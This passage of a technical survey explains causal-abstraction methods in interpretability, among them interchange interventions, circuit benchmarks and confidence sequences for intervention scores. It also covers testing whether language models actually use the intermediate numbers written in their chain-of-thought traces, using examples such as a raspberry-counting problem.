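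Path patching tests a connection between components. To find out whether the product site feeds the adding site directly, the researcher runs the base question with the source's product, freezes the components that might carry the change by other routes, and records the value the adding site receives. The researcher then runs the base question again, replacing only the adding site's input with this recorded value. Geiger and colleagues express this as one interchange intervention nested inside another. The high-level model being tested has a variable for each site and an arrow between them. Path patching can show whether the arrow matters, but not whether the second site performs addition.

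Sub-circuit analysis cuts all the connections outside a proposed circuit and checks whether the behaviour remains. Its high-level model has an input, an output and an on/off switch. The output is the full network's when the switch is off, and the behaviour the circuit is supposed to preserve when it is on. The model has no variable for the product, so a circuit that runs algorithm A and one that runs algorithm B could both pass by giving the same answers.

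Causal scrubbing also tests the model with a switch, though it seems closer to IIA because it starts from an explicit high-level model. The researcher replaces the activations on every connection in the network, using random inputs for connections outside the circuit and inputs that agree with the base on the relevant variable for those inside. For example, the product site might receive activations from a bush with 4 clusters of 30 berries, which also makes 120, and the answer should stay at 187. Geiger and colleagues observe that the high-level model is used only to select these inputs. The researcher never intervenes on it, so it never has to predict a new answer such as 217.

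Scrubbing is still a demanding test. If the hypothesized site is wrong, the path the network actually uses probably lies outside the circuit, where the random activations will disrupt it. But scrubbing checks whether differences that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis really are, whereas an interchange intervention checks whether a relevant difference has the predicted effect.

### Two things called faithfulness

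People call a circuit faithful if its parts alone reproduce the network's behaviour, or if a site in it carries the variable that the hypothesis names. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues tests these separately, in two tracks with their own leaderboards. Both tracks use the same four open language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and the same four tasks. The tasks are arithmetic, indirect object identification (IOI), and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about the colours of objects and one about grade-school science. In IOI, the model might read that Mary and John went shopping and that John then handed an apple to someone, and has to supply the name Mary. The track that tests for variables also uses RAVEL, a set of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities.

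In the circuit track, a method ranks the connections in the network by importance. The benchmark keeps a fraction of them, replaces the rest with activations from a source prompt, and computes

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is how much higher the network scores the base's correct answer than the source's, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything replaced. A circuit with $f = 1$ has the same $m$ as the full network. The benchmark computes $f$ for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is perfect.

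CPR and CMD can disagree because a circuit can outperform the network by leaving out components that hurt performance. In later results on the benchmark, one method had a CPR of 3.20 for IOI on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. Averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the full network did, with both preferences measured relative to the empty circuit's. Such circuits may be useful for finding helpful components, but they describe the network's behavior poorly.

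The best method overall, EAP-IG-inputs, estimates the importance of connections from gradients instead of patching them one by one. On arithmetic in Llama-3.1, the largest of the four models, it had a CMD of 0.00, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known IOI circuit. The best method ranked a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it 81% of the time. Exact patching of single connections did so only 28% of the time, less than the random baseline's 44%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have scored lower because it used fewer examples, and that removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

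In the variable track, each submission specifies a site and a set of coordinates for a named variable, and is scored by IIA on every task except IOI. For multiple choice, the hypothesis is that the model finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the right answer is fourth and labelled D in the base question, but second and labelled R in the source. Swapping in the source's position should give B, the base's second letter, while swapping in the source's answer letter should give R. Such pairs therefore distinguish a site that holds only the position from one that holds only the answer letter.

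These are the scores for Llama-3.1, in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Task and variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours: answer letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Colours: answer position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Science: answer letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
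| Science: answer position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Cities: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Cities: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Addition: carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a vector as a much longer list of mostly inactive features, did worse than plain neurons in every row. They learn their features without information about which variable to find, whereas DAS trains on the causal model's predictions, so it isn't surprising that DAS has the highest average everywhere.

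An inert site would score differently in each row. In the city task, half the prompts ask about the attribute the researcher swaps and half ask about another one, whose answer should not change. An inert site therefore scores at least about 50%, and the 58% for the country is only slightly higher. The multiple-choice pairs change the position, the letters or both. When only the letters change, swapping the position should have no effect, so an inert site scores about a third if the three kinds of pair count equally. The 77% average for the position is much stronger evidence than the 58%.

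The two kinds of faithfulness give different results for addition. Llama-3.1's arithmetic circuits reproduce its preferences almost perfectly, but the evidence that any site holds a carry is weak. The best DAS score, 65%, is higher than expected from a site that has no effect or one that holds the finished answer, and Mueller and colleagues call it a faint sign of success. They describe the results for Gemma-2 as at chance. These models may not carry the one at all, which would fit the parallel pathways that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, or they may represent the carry in a form that no rotation can isolate.

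Later entries have improved on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that used the benchmark. Combining several ranking methods raised the CPR for IOI on GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, from 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs to 2.43. CMD had less room to improve. A method that discarded connections with inconsistent effects scored 0.02 on the same task, against 0.03 for the best gradient-based baselines. With Llama-3.1 on the colour questions, it did far worse than the baselines, scoring 0.45 against 0.09. Only one team entered the variable track. It made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear maps, although a non-linear map also has more freedom to fit a false hypothesis.

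*From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses the local geometry of activation space to find features without supervision. Its method consistently beat the other unsupervised methods on the colour and city tasks. The paper claims in one place that the method also surpasses supervised methods, but elsewhere only that it is often competitive with them. The results come from the validation sets, so they can't be compared directly with scores on the private test sets.

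### From a list of heads to a causal model

A submission to the circuit track is a list of connections with importance scores. We can't compute interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) from the list alone, because it doesn't specify what the network should output after a swap. To predict that output, we have to add variables, the values they can take, and functions that connect them.

If we gave every component a variable whose value is its activations, and copied the network's own weights as the functions, the resulting model would match the network under every swap but explain nothing. Claiming that many different activations mean the same thing is more useful because that claim can be wrong.

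Mueller and colleagues took this step for part of a well-known IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had found four attention heads that make the model less likely to repeat the subject's name (John, in the example above). These heads seemed to carry two signals: which name is the subject, and where it appears. The causal model gives each signal its own variable. If $s_{\text{name}}$ and $s_{\text{place}}$ are $+1$ when the signal agrees with the sentence and $-1$ when a swap has reversed it, the model has roughly the form

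$$\text{preference for the indirect object} = a + b\,s_{\text{name}} + c\,s_{\text{place}},$$

with the constants fitted to the network's behaviour. Now there is something to test. Putting in the name signal from a sentence with the two names exchanged should reverse $s_{\text{name}}$ and leave $s_{\text{place}}$ alone, so the preference should change by $2b$.

The output here is a number, so Mueller and colleagues scored the hypothesis by mean squared error, where lower is better. When they could assign only whole heads to each variable, the best arrangement put the place signal in three heads and the name signal in the fourth, with errors of 2.45 and 2.82. Using DAS to pick out directions within the heads reduced these errors to 2.20 and 2.08. The original list of four heads could not have shown that the two signals can be partly separated by head, or that heads are not quite the right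 units.

### When researchers watch the score

An IIA from 1,000 pairs is an estimate of the score over all the pairs the researcher might have drawn. For $n$ scores between 0 and 1, a standard 95% interval extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

on each side of the average, which is about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 pairs. This holds if the researcher fixed $n$ in advance and drew every pair from the same distribution.

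Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that interpretability researchers often check the score as it comes in, and may stop once it looks good. If a researcher testing up to 1,000 pairs looks after every 100 and stops when the whole confidence interval is above 90%, a lucky run has ten chances to end the experiment instead of one. Researchers also often look for failures. Someone who notices that the carry hypothesis fails on large numbers might test more large numbers, and the plain average would then describe a harder set of pairs than the claim does.

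Asiaee's remedy for early stopping is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct *together* with 95% probability, however many the researcher looks at. The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes:

$$\hat\theta_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

Here $\hat\theta_n$ is the average so far, and the $\delta_n$ add up to 0.05. The drawback is a wider interval, about 9.5 points each way at 1,000 pairs.

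We can get a tighter interval by imagining a gambler who bets against each possible value of the true score. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20, so we can reject any value against which the stake has grown that much. These intervals narrow quickly when the scores vary little.

Asiaee allows a search for failures by mixing the researcher's preferred interventions with draws from the original distribution. Asiaee then weights each result to correct for how much the search changed the intervention's probability, so an intervention made twice as likely counts half as much. The weighted average still estimates the original score.

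The first experiments used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee compressed one of its hidden layers in several ways and tested whether each version still matched the original after swaps. One version kept the 256 most variable of 512 neurons. When each swap replaced about a tenth of the retained neurons, this version matched the original 99% of the time, and the betting method certified a score of at least 90% after 64 samples, compared with 1,141 for the simpler intervals. When each swap replaced about half the neurons, it matched only 69% of the time, and none of the reported compressions could be certified at 90%. Match rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the swaps.

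Asiaee then tested IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small by measuring recovery, the share of the model's preference for the right name that returns when the circuit's activations are copied from a normal prompt into a corrupted one. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads all recovered between 95.9% and 97.2%. With 2,000 samples, the simple intervals extended 7 points each way and the betting intervals about half a point. Certifying at least 90% recovery took 110 samples for the 3-head circuit and 102 for the 13-head circuit. These results are precise evidence that the three heads can restore the behaviour, but they show little about what the other ten do.

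Searching for failures did not reduce the number of samples needed. To show that a poor compression scored below 70%, ordinary random sampling needed a median of 88 samples, and a search that learned from past failures needed 118. To certify a good compression, random sampling needed 1,217 and the search needed 3,800. There were only five runs of each, so the first difference may be noise.

Each bracketed score in the table above is the highest across layers, and an ordinary confidence interval is too optimistic for a score chosen as the best of many candidates. Asiaee's simplest correction divides the 5% error rate among all the candidates, including those the researcher discarded.

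The guarantee covers the estimate of a score, and Asiaee states that it doesn't show whether the explanation has captured the right causal structure. If a researcher tested raspberry algorithm A only on pairs where A and B agree, the procedure would certify a near-perfect score for A even if the network ran B.

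## How can a written reasoning trace be turned into a testable causal model?

Before anyone can test a trace the way researchers test a circuit hypothesis, someone has to turn the text into a causal model. That takes five things:

- a division of the text into steps
- a variable for each step, with the range of values it could take
- a function for each variable, giving the value the step would have had if earlier steps had been different
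- a site for each variable, where an intervention can set its value
- a scope, meaning the set of inputs for which the same variables and arrows should hold.

A trace records a single run, so it shows one input and one value for each variable. A causal model also needs the range of values each variable can take, the functions that relate the variables, and the inputs it covers. These concern other runs, so even a detailed trace doesn't contain them, and whoever builds the model has to add them. If the model then fails the test, either the trace was unfaithful or the builder made a mistake in what they added.

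### The raspberry trace in full

For "6 * 20 = 120; 120 + 67 = 187", the mapping looks like this:

| Part of the mapping | Choice for the raspberry trace | Does the text supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | one for the berries in clusters, one for the total | Yes, with one sentence for each |
| Values | $m$ and $t$ can be any whole number from 0 up | No, only 120 and 187 appear |
| Functions | $m = c \times f$ and $t = m + l$ | Partly: the operations appear, but for one set of numbers |
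| Sites | the number after each equals sign | Yes, for the use claim |
| Scope | bushes with at least two equal clusters and some loose fruit | No |

Tan used one variable for each of the three numbers in the question, one for the product and one for the answer. The 120 at the start of the second calculation is a copy of the first 120, and the 67 is a copy of a number in the question. A more detailed causal model would give each copy its own variable, so that we could test whether the language model copies correctly.

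The functions are the most natural reading of the text, but not the only one. The line "6 * 20 = 120" also fits $m = 6f$, which would give the wrong product for a bush with 5 clusters. We reject that reading because we know from the question what the 6 refers to.

A causal model built from one trace may not fit a problem that needs different steps. A bush with a single cluster needs no multiplication, so the language model might write only "20 + 67 = 87", and nothing in the trace would correspond to $m$. A bush with clusters of two sizes would need an extra step. Tan avoided this mismatch by building a separate causal model for each language model's trace on each of 27 problems, with between 3 and 10 variables besides the answer. Each causal model covered only versions of one problem with different numbers. This narrow scope makes the claim easier to defend, but a good result on one problem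 implies little about how the language model handles another.

With these choices made, the trace predicts an answer for any product we write into it, but not every edit is sensible. Tan excluded edits that would give a negative or fractional answer or an unrealistic intermediate quantity. However, any edit to the product contradicts the question, which still describes 6 clusters of 20.

### A judgement in prose

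Suppose a model reads about a trial and has to choose between A, guilty, and B, not guilty. It writes, "The witness seems unreliable, so B." This reasoning has two steps, a premise and a verdict, and each is easy to find in the text.

The sentence doesn't specify the full function, because it gives the verdict only for an unreliable witness. The verdict for a reliable witness might be A, or the rest of the evidence might be so weak that B would be right either way. If a researcher changes "unreliable" to "reliable" and the model still answers B, the model may not have used the edit, or it may have used it and still reached B because the other evidence was too weak.

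Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, use artificial tasks for this reason, noting that tasks in ordinary language usually have no unique, verifiable answer after an edit. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, does not use a function. Instead, a second language model rewrites a step to contradict the original, and the score depends on how much the final answer changes in meaning. This can show whether the step matters, but not whether the answer changed correctly. It would also count an unchanged B against the witness trace, even if B were still the right verdict.

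The range of values chosen for a variable can also cause a problem. Suppose the researcher rates reliability from 0 to 10, giving a 4 to a witness who is vague about the time and a 1 to a witness convicted of perjury, but the model writes the same sentence about both. Geiger and colleagues note that an alignment fails if one low-level state has to stand for two values of the same variable. Here the sentence would have to mean both 4 and 1, so the mapping is undefined and the abstraction fails before any text is edited.

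The researcher could fix this by merging everything below 5 into "unreliable". But the model might write the same sentence about the perjurer and the vague witness, then answer B for the perjurer and A for the vague witness. The verdict would then have to depend on the description of the case as well as on the sentence. The researcher would need to add an arrow to the graph directly from the question to the verdict, even though nothing in the trace indicates one.

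The raspberry trace meets the condition because different products produce different numerals. The condition would still hold if the model sometimes wrote "one hundred and twenty", since two texts can map to the same value. But if the model rounded, writing "about 100 in the clusters" for both 98 and 103, the mapping would be undefined for exact products, even though the task would still be arithmetic.

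### A trace that backtracks

Suppose the model writes: "6 * 20 = 130. Wait, that is wrong. 6 * 20 = 120. 120 + 67 = 187." The functions are easy to guess, but the scope fails because a causal model has a fixed set of variables, and this trace contains a doubt and a second attempt only because the first attempt was wrong. On the next bush the model may get the product right immediately, and those two steps would disappear. Changing 130 to 120 in this trace can have the same effect, because it removes the reason to write "wait".

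The intervention sites are also unclear because the trace has two values for the product. A researcher who edits the first may be changing a number that the model was about to discard.

We can extend the causal model to allow for correction. Let $m_1$ be the first attempt, and suppose the model always checks it and recalculates if it is wrong. The product it goes on to use is then

$$m = \begin{cases} m_1 & \text{if } m_1 = c \times f \\ c \times f & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

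Adding a correction step changes the prediction. If we set the first attempt to 206, the simple causal model predicts an answer of 273, while the extended one predicts that the language model will correct the error and answer 187. The researcher has to choose one causal model before running the test, because otherwise either result could count as a success. Tan's causal models had no correction step, so when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 corrected an edited number, the edit counted as a failure.

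Backtracking is too common for researchers to exclude traces that contain it. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied traces from three reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long traces before answering. The models checked an intermediate step and moved on about 19 times per trace. On competition mathematics, one of them averaged 456 steps per problem. *ReasoningFlow* turns each trace into a graph whose arrows include "attack", for a step that contradicts or corrects an earlier one, and "backtrack", for a switch to a different plan. The graph records where a correction happened in that run but doesn't include a rule for when one would have happened in another run.

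Their graphs also show that 80% of the erroneous steps in these traces have no path to the final answer, often because the model abandoned that line of work. A causal model that linked every step to the answer would wrongly predict that editing any of these erroneous steps would change the answer.

### The whole generation process as the low-level model

For the use claim, the sites are stretches of written text. One pass through the network produces only one token, so the low-level model has to be the whole process of generation. Its variables are the question $q$ and the tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, and each token has the mechanism

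$$y_i = \arg\max_v \; \ell_v(q, y_{<i}).$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the score the network gives to token $v$, $y_{<i}$ is everything it has written so far, and $\arg\max$ picks the token with the highest score. This rule is called greedy decoding, or temperature 0. Under it, the text so far fully determines the next token, as the deterministic version of the theory requires.

An intervention fixes some tokens and lets the model regenerate all the later ones. This is why Tan cut off PaLM Bison's response after the edited number. Leaving "120 + 67 = 187" in place would also have fixed the total, and the causal model would have predicted 187 whatever the product was.

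The boundaries of the site also matter. Suppose we take the product 206 from a bush with 2 clusters of 103 and insert it into a trace about a bush with 6 clusters of 20. If the site is only the number after the equals sign, the edited trace contains "6 * 20 = 206", which is false. If the site is the whole calculation, the trace contains "2 * 103 = 206", which is true but describes the wrong bush. The causal model treats both edits as $m = 206$, but a language model might correct one and accept the other.

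Tan edited only the number. This amounts to an interchange intervention because a suitable source question would have put 206 in the same place, though Tan didn't run such a question. If the site were the whole calculation, the value map would be undefined for "6 * 20 = 206" unless the model made that mistake on some input.

### Fixing the random draws

Language models often run with random sampling instead, picking each token in proportion to its probability. Two runs can then differ even when nobody has edited anything, so a changed answer isn't clear evidence that the edit caused it. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gets around this by treating the randomness as another input. For each position and each possible token, the software draws a random number $g_{i,v}$ from a standard Gumbel distribution, adds it to the token's score, and takes the highest sum:

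$$y_i = \arg\max_v \big[\ell_v(q, y_{<i}) + g_{i,v}\big].$$

The model then samples each token with its correct probability, but all the randomness comes from the numbers $g$. If we save these numbers, edit the text and run the model again with the same ones, any difference in the output comes from the edit. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this technique to generate counterfactual student writing. If we didn't save them, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers numbers that are consistent with the observed text.

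That paper also distinguishes interventions from counterfactuals. An intervention shows what the model tends to write after a change, while a counterfactual is what one particular text would have been if the change had been made and the random draws had stayed the same. A claim that the model used a single trace is a counterfactual claim. To test a claim about how a model generally uses its traces, we can rerun the model with new draws and average the results.

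Reusing the draws favours the original output. Suppose the model in the trial example gave A and B equal probability and happened to pick B. After we change "unreliable" to "reliable", the probability of B falls to 20%. With new draws the model would answer B 20% of the time. With the original draws, the figure is 40%, because every set of draws that produces B at the lower probability also produces it at the higher one:

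$$P(\text{B after the edit} \mid \text{B before}) = \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.4.$$

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that counterfactuals of this kind always make the originally observed token more likely. A test with fixed draws can therefore make a trace seem less influential than a test with new draws. But if the model was 99% sure of its first answer, the figure would be $0.2/0.99$, or about 20%, so the choice of draws hardly matters for a question as easy as the raspberry problem.

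Greedy decoding should give the same output for the same prompt, but in practice it doesn't always. Pan and Pan sent requests to commercial models at temperature 0, and when a service gave different responses to the same request, they kept the first complete one. A researcher who tests such a model should also repeat the unedited prompt to measure how often the answer changes without an edit.

### Sites in the hidden states

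For the report claim, the sites are hidden states. The low-level model is still the generation process, but its variables now include the network's activations as well as its tokens. The trace shows what to look for, such as a product of 120, but not which layer, position or coordinates to look in, so the researcher has to search for a site, as in the test of the carry.

A search for evidence that the hidden states computed the product has to be limited to positions before the number appears, such as the equals sign. Once the model has written 120, the hidden states at that position contain 120 because the token is their input. Finding it there shows only that the network can represent a number it has just read.

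Some models reason without writing anything, by feeding the vector from their last layer back in as the next input at each step. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats each of these vectors as a causal variable, replaces one, and lets the change carry through to the later steps. The architecture determines the steps and the places to intervene, so researchers don't have to search for them, but nothing identifies what each vector represents. A written trace does name its quantities, but it doesn't show where the network represents them.

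### How much does readable text settle?

Tan argues that traces remove two of the main difficulties in causal abstraction. When researchers study hidden states, they don't know in advance which part of the network matches a variable, or which activations stand for which value. In a trace, researchers can read both directly. For example, they can see which number is the product and set it to 206 by typing 206 over it. Tan concludes that traces require neither an alignment search nor interchange interventions.

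This is largely right for arithmetic under the use claim, because a numeral has a clear value and the sign beside it suggests the function. The researcher still has to decide where each site begins and ends and whether to model copied numbers separately, but these are small decisions that others can check.

Tan edited the question's numbers in the question rather than in the trace. Those numbers usually first appear in the trace partway through an equation, and the models had trouble continuing from a half-finished equation. These edits therefore test how a model uses the question. Only the edits to intermediate results, such as the 120, test whether it uses what it has written.

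The argument depends on numerals more than on text in general. In the witness example, we know where the words are, but not how many values a variable for "unreliable" should have or what the other values would imply. In the backtracking example, we aren't even sure of the location.

The argument does not hold for the report claim, because we can read the 120 in the trace and replace it without learning which activations represented it, or whether any did. Tan could test only the use claim, since the hidden states of the three models in the study were not public. Tan suggests repeating the experiments on models whose internal states researchers can inspect.

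### Drawing the graph by hand

Tan's graphs came from reading each trace and deciding which numbers fed into which. This works for short calculations, and people can also label much harder text consistently. For *ReasoningFlow*, four of its authors annotated 31 long traces, with two working independently on each. They chose from 8 types of step and 14 types of relation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.89 for the steps and 0.92 for the relations. But one author had already divided the traces into steps, so these figures don't measure agreement on where steps begin and end.

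High agreement shows that people read the text in the same way, but they can still be wrong about which steps the language model depends on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took traces from two reasoning models on GSM8K problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence with greedy decoding. They showed 80 people a target sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which earlier sentence's removal had changed the target. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

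In one example, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence already gives this distance, but deleting it made no real difference. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did matter, because the model then wrote something like "So first, maybe I should find..." instead of the target.

This result shows that a hand-drawn graph is a hypothesis about the model, even when every reader would draw the same one. It doesn't show that such graphs misread traces 71% of the time, because the model may have made its points in a different order and still done the same calculation later. Deleting a sentence also differs from setting a variable. The raspberry equations predict an answer for a product of 206, but not for a missing product.

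### Programs and fixed vocabularies

Pan and Pan avoid reading errors by generating arithmetic problems, logic circuits and network puzzles from known graphs. After they edit an intermediate value, a program recalculates everything that depends on it, which gives the exact answer even when the language model got the original problem wrong.

The graph describes the task, though, and the model may have solved the task in another way. Pan and Pan also present each edited task as a new problem rather than inserting the edit into the model's own trace. A model could pass by solving the new problem entirely in its hidden states, so this procedure can't establish the use claim by itself. We could apply the same kind of program to a graph taken from the trace. Its calculations would be exact, but it would reproduce any mistake in the graph.

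Another approach is to restrict what the model can write. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, study driving systems that produce a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before planning a path. The decision takes one value from a fixed list, such as "yield", "lane keeping" or "turn right". Every trace has the same stages, so one graph can cover a wide range of inputs. Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by intervention. In a faithful system, overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" should make the car's planned path turn right.

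This approach can build false assumptions into the graph. Foutter and colleagues assume a chain in which each stage depends only on the one before it, so the path depends only on the decision. But "turn right" doesn't describe the shape of the corner, so a competent driving system also has to use what it sees of the road. It would violate the chain even if it always followed its stated decision. The description and justification are also still free text, which raises the same difficulties as the witness sentence.

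Foutter and colleagues consider this kind of intervention impractical as a training target, so they train a second system to check whether the stages are consistent with each other. They acknowledge that a trace can be perfectly consistent even if the first system computed its path some other way.

### Asking another language model

Hand annotation is slow, so researchers increasingly use a second language model instead. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which instructs the model to list the facts and earlier steps that each step directly uses, rate its confidence in each link from 0 to 1, and leave out any link below 0.3.

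Dividing a trace into steps can already introduce errors. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses rules that merge fragments shorter than 100 characters. On science questions, the resulting boundaries for one model's traces agreed with those chosen by GPT-5 Mini 91.5% of the time. Such rules suit long traces, but the two sentences of PaLM Bison's raspberry trace total only 95 characters. The rule would merge them into a single step, leaving the causal model without a separate variable for the product.

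The arrows are harder to get right. Lee and colleagues scored several language models against their human annotations using F1, which combines the share of proposed relations that are correct with the share of correct relations found. The best model scored 0.65 out of 1. When the researchers instead corrected 30 machine-made graphs, the score against the corrected versions was 0.87. People correcting a graph may leave in a doubtful arrow that they wouldn't have drawn themselves, so the lower figure is probably the safer guide.

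Two language models can also produce different reasoning graphs for the same problem. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) compared the graphs that a Gemini model and a GPT model each produced for 6,550 problems. The two graphs had the same depth for 66% of the problems and the same number of steps for 47%. Identical graphs have the same number of steps, so the models produced identical graphs for at most 47% of the problems.

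Some of this disagreement may have no correct resolution. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* defines a step's dependencies as a smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the question, is enough to derive it. If we allow two operations in one inference, the raspberry total follows from the question alone, and the arrow from the product to the total disappears. The definition requires each derivation to be "local", which presumably prevents this, but someone still has to decide how large a local inference can be. And if a trace states the product twice, either statement is enough, so two different graphs satisfy the definition.

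Even if every arrow is correct, the causal model still needs a function that computes each step's value from the steps it depends on. An arrow from the product to the total implies that changing the product can change the total, but it doesn't predict a total of 273. We can read the function for the arithmetic off the equation. The witness example has no equation, so a second model could invent a function, but the test would then partly measure that model's views about evidence.

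Lee and colleagues also compared their graphs with a measure of how much each step affects later ones inside the network. They blocked the model's attention to one step and recorded how much its predictions for a later step changed. On mathematics traces from one model, these scores predicted the graph's arrows little better than linking each step to its nearest predecessors did. The mismatch could mean that the traces are unfaithful, the measure is poor, or the second model drew the wrong arrows.

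An error in extracting the causal graph from a trace can look like unfaithfulness. Suppose a second model reads the raspberry trace and draws arrows to the total only from the numbers in the question. Its graph predicts that the answer will stay at 187 when we change the 120 written in the trace to 206. PaLM Bison answered 273, as its trace implied, but a test against this graph would count that answer as a failure.

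## Does the answer follow when a written step is changed?

When Tan changed the 120 in PaLM Bison's reasoning trace for the raspberry problem to 206, the model answered 273, as the claim that it uses its written steps predicts. This one result could be due to chance. The full experiment covered 27 GSM8K problems and three models, with 1,323 to 1,403 edits per model.

For each number in a question and each intermediate result in a trace, Tan generated up to ten replacement values. They usually ranged from 0 to 100, or to twice the original number if that was larger. An edit succeeded if the language model's final answer matched the causal model's answer after the same change. These are the average success rates, in per cent, with each model's ordinary accuracy on the full GSM8K test set for comparison:

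| Model | Edits to the question | Edits to intermediate results | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 94.8 | 60.3 | 77.4 |
| Cohere Command | 66.5 | 66.3 | 31.7 |
| Google PaLM Bison | 81.1 | 80.3 | 65.9 |

The edits nearly always change the predicted answer, so a model that ignored them would almost never give that answer. Even a match rate of 60.3% is therefore good evidence that GPT-3.5 often used the numbers it had written.

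GPT-3.5 solved 94.8% of the problems with altered questions, so weak arithmetic can't explain why it missed four in ten of the edits to its trace. Command failed on a third of the altered questions, even though it could write a fresh trace for each one, so many of its failures on trace edits may also be plain mistakes. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because a model has to solve the whole problem after a question edit but only the remaining steps after a trace edit.

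Results also varied widely between problems, which the averages don't show. On one problem, GPT-3.5 followed none of the edits to its intermediate results, while the other two models followed all of theirs. On two other problems, GPT-3.5 followed every edit, so whether it uses its reasoning seems to depend on the trace.

Much more capable models have since replaced all three, so these rates can't be applied to current systems. The design is still worth studying because it checks whether the model gives a specific new answer, which many later experiments don't do.

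### Taking the value from another run

Tan chose the 206 by hand. In an interchange intervention, the value would come from the model's own run on a source question. With the earlier source bush of 5 clusters of 30 and 10 loose berries, the procedure would be:

1. Run the model on the source question. Suppose it writes "5 * 30 = 150; 150 + 10 = 160".
2. Run it on the original question, cut the trace off after the product, and replace the 120 with the source's 150.
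3. Let the model continue, and compare its answer with the causal model's prediction, $150 + 67 = 217$.

Taking a numeral from a source run limits the test to values the model writes, even though a copied 150 is the same text as a typed one. A hand-picked range of 0 to 240 would include 113, which is prime, so it can't be the total for a bush with several equal clusters of several berries. Drawing source questions from a stated distribution also fixes how often each value comes up, which affects IIA.

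The source run matters more when the step is in prose. To change "The witness seems unreliable", a researcher could write an opposite sentence, or could run the model on a similar case with a more reliable witness and use the sentence it writes there. With the second approach, the researcher doesn't have to guess how the model would describe a different witness.

Swapping whole sentences also allows a control. If the source bush has 4 clusters of 30, its sentence will contain "4 * 30 = 120". Putting that sentence into the original trace changes the text but not the product, so the answer should stay at 187. If the answer changes, the model is responding to something in the sentence other than the product.

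### What to do with the later steps

After changing a step, the researcher must either delete the text that follows it and let the model write a new continuation, as Tan did, or keep the original later steps and ask only for a new answer.

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, tried both. They replaced one step at a time with an irrelevant fact on a similar topic, rewritten in the style of the original step. Then they measured how much less probable the model's original answer became:

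$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)}).$$

Here $a$ is the original answer, $q$ the question, $r$ the original trace, and $r^{(i)}$ the trace after replacing step $i$. A score of $s_i$ means that the original answer has become $e^{s_i}$ times less likely, so a score of 0.69 halves its probability. In a third version, they deleted step $i$ and everything after it without putting anything in its place. These are the average scores on GSM8K for three small open models, which they had first fine-tuned on answers alone:

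| Model | Later steps regenerated | Later steps kept | Step and all later steps deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 | 1.10 | 3.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 | 0.43 | 3.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 | 0.30 | 2.54 |

Swaroop and colleagues treat a higher score as more faithful in all three versions. This is doubtful for the middle column. If we change the raspberry product but keep "120 + 67 = 187", the causal model still predicts 187. If the language model became less sure of 187, the product would be affecting the answer by a route that the trace doesn't describe, which is evidence against the trace's faithfulness. The last step is an exception because there are no later steps to keep, so an average over all the steps mixes the two cases.

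Regenerating the later steps is therefore the better test of the use claim. It also allows a stricter check than checking the final answer alone. After the 206, the model should write "206 + 67 = 273", and a model that reached 273 through some other line would not be following the trace. However, a model free to write new steps can also use them to undo the edit.

### When the model puts the number right

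An edited product contradicts the question, so a model that notices can multiply 6 by 20 again and restore the 120.

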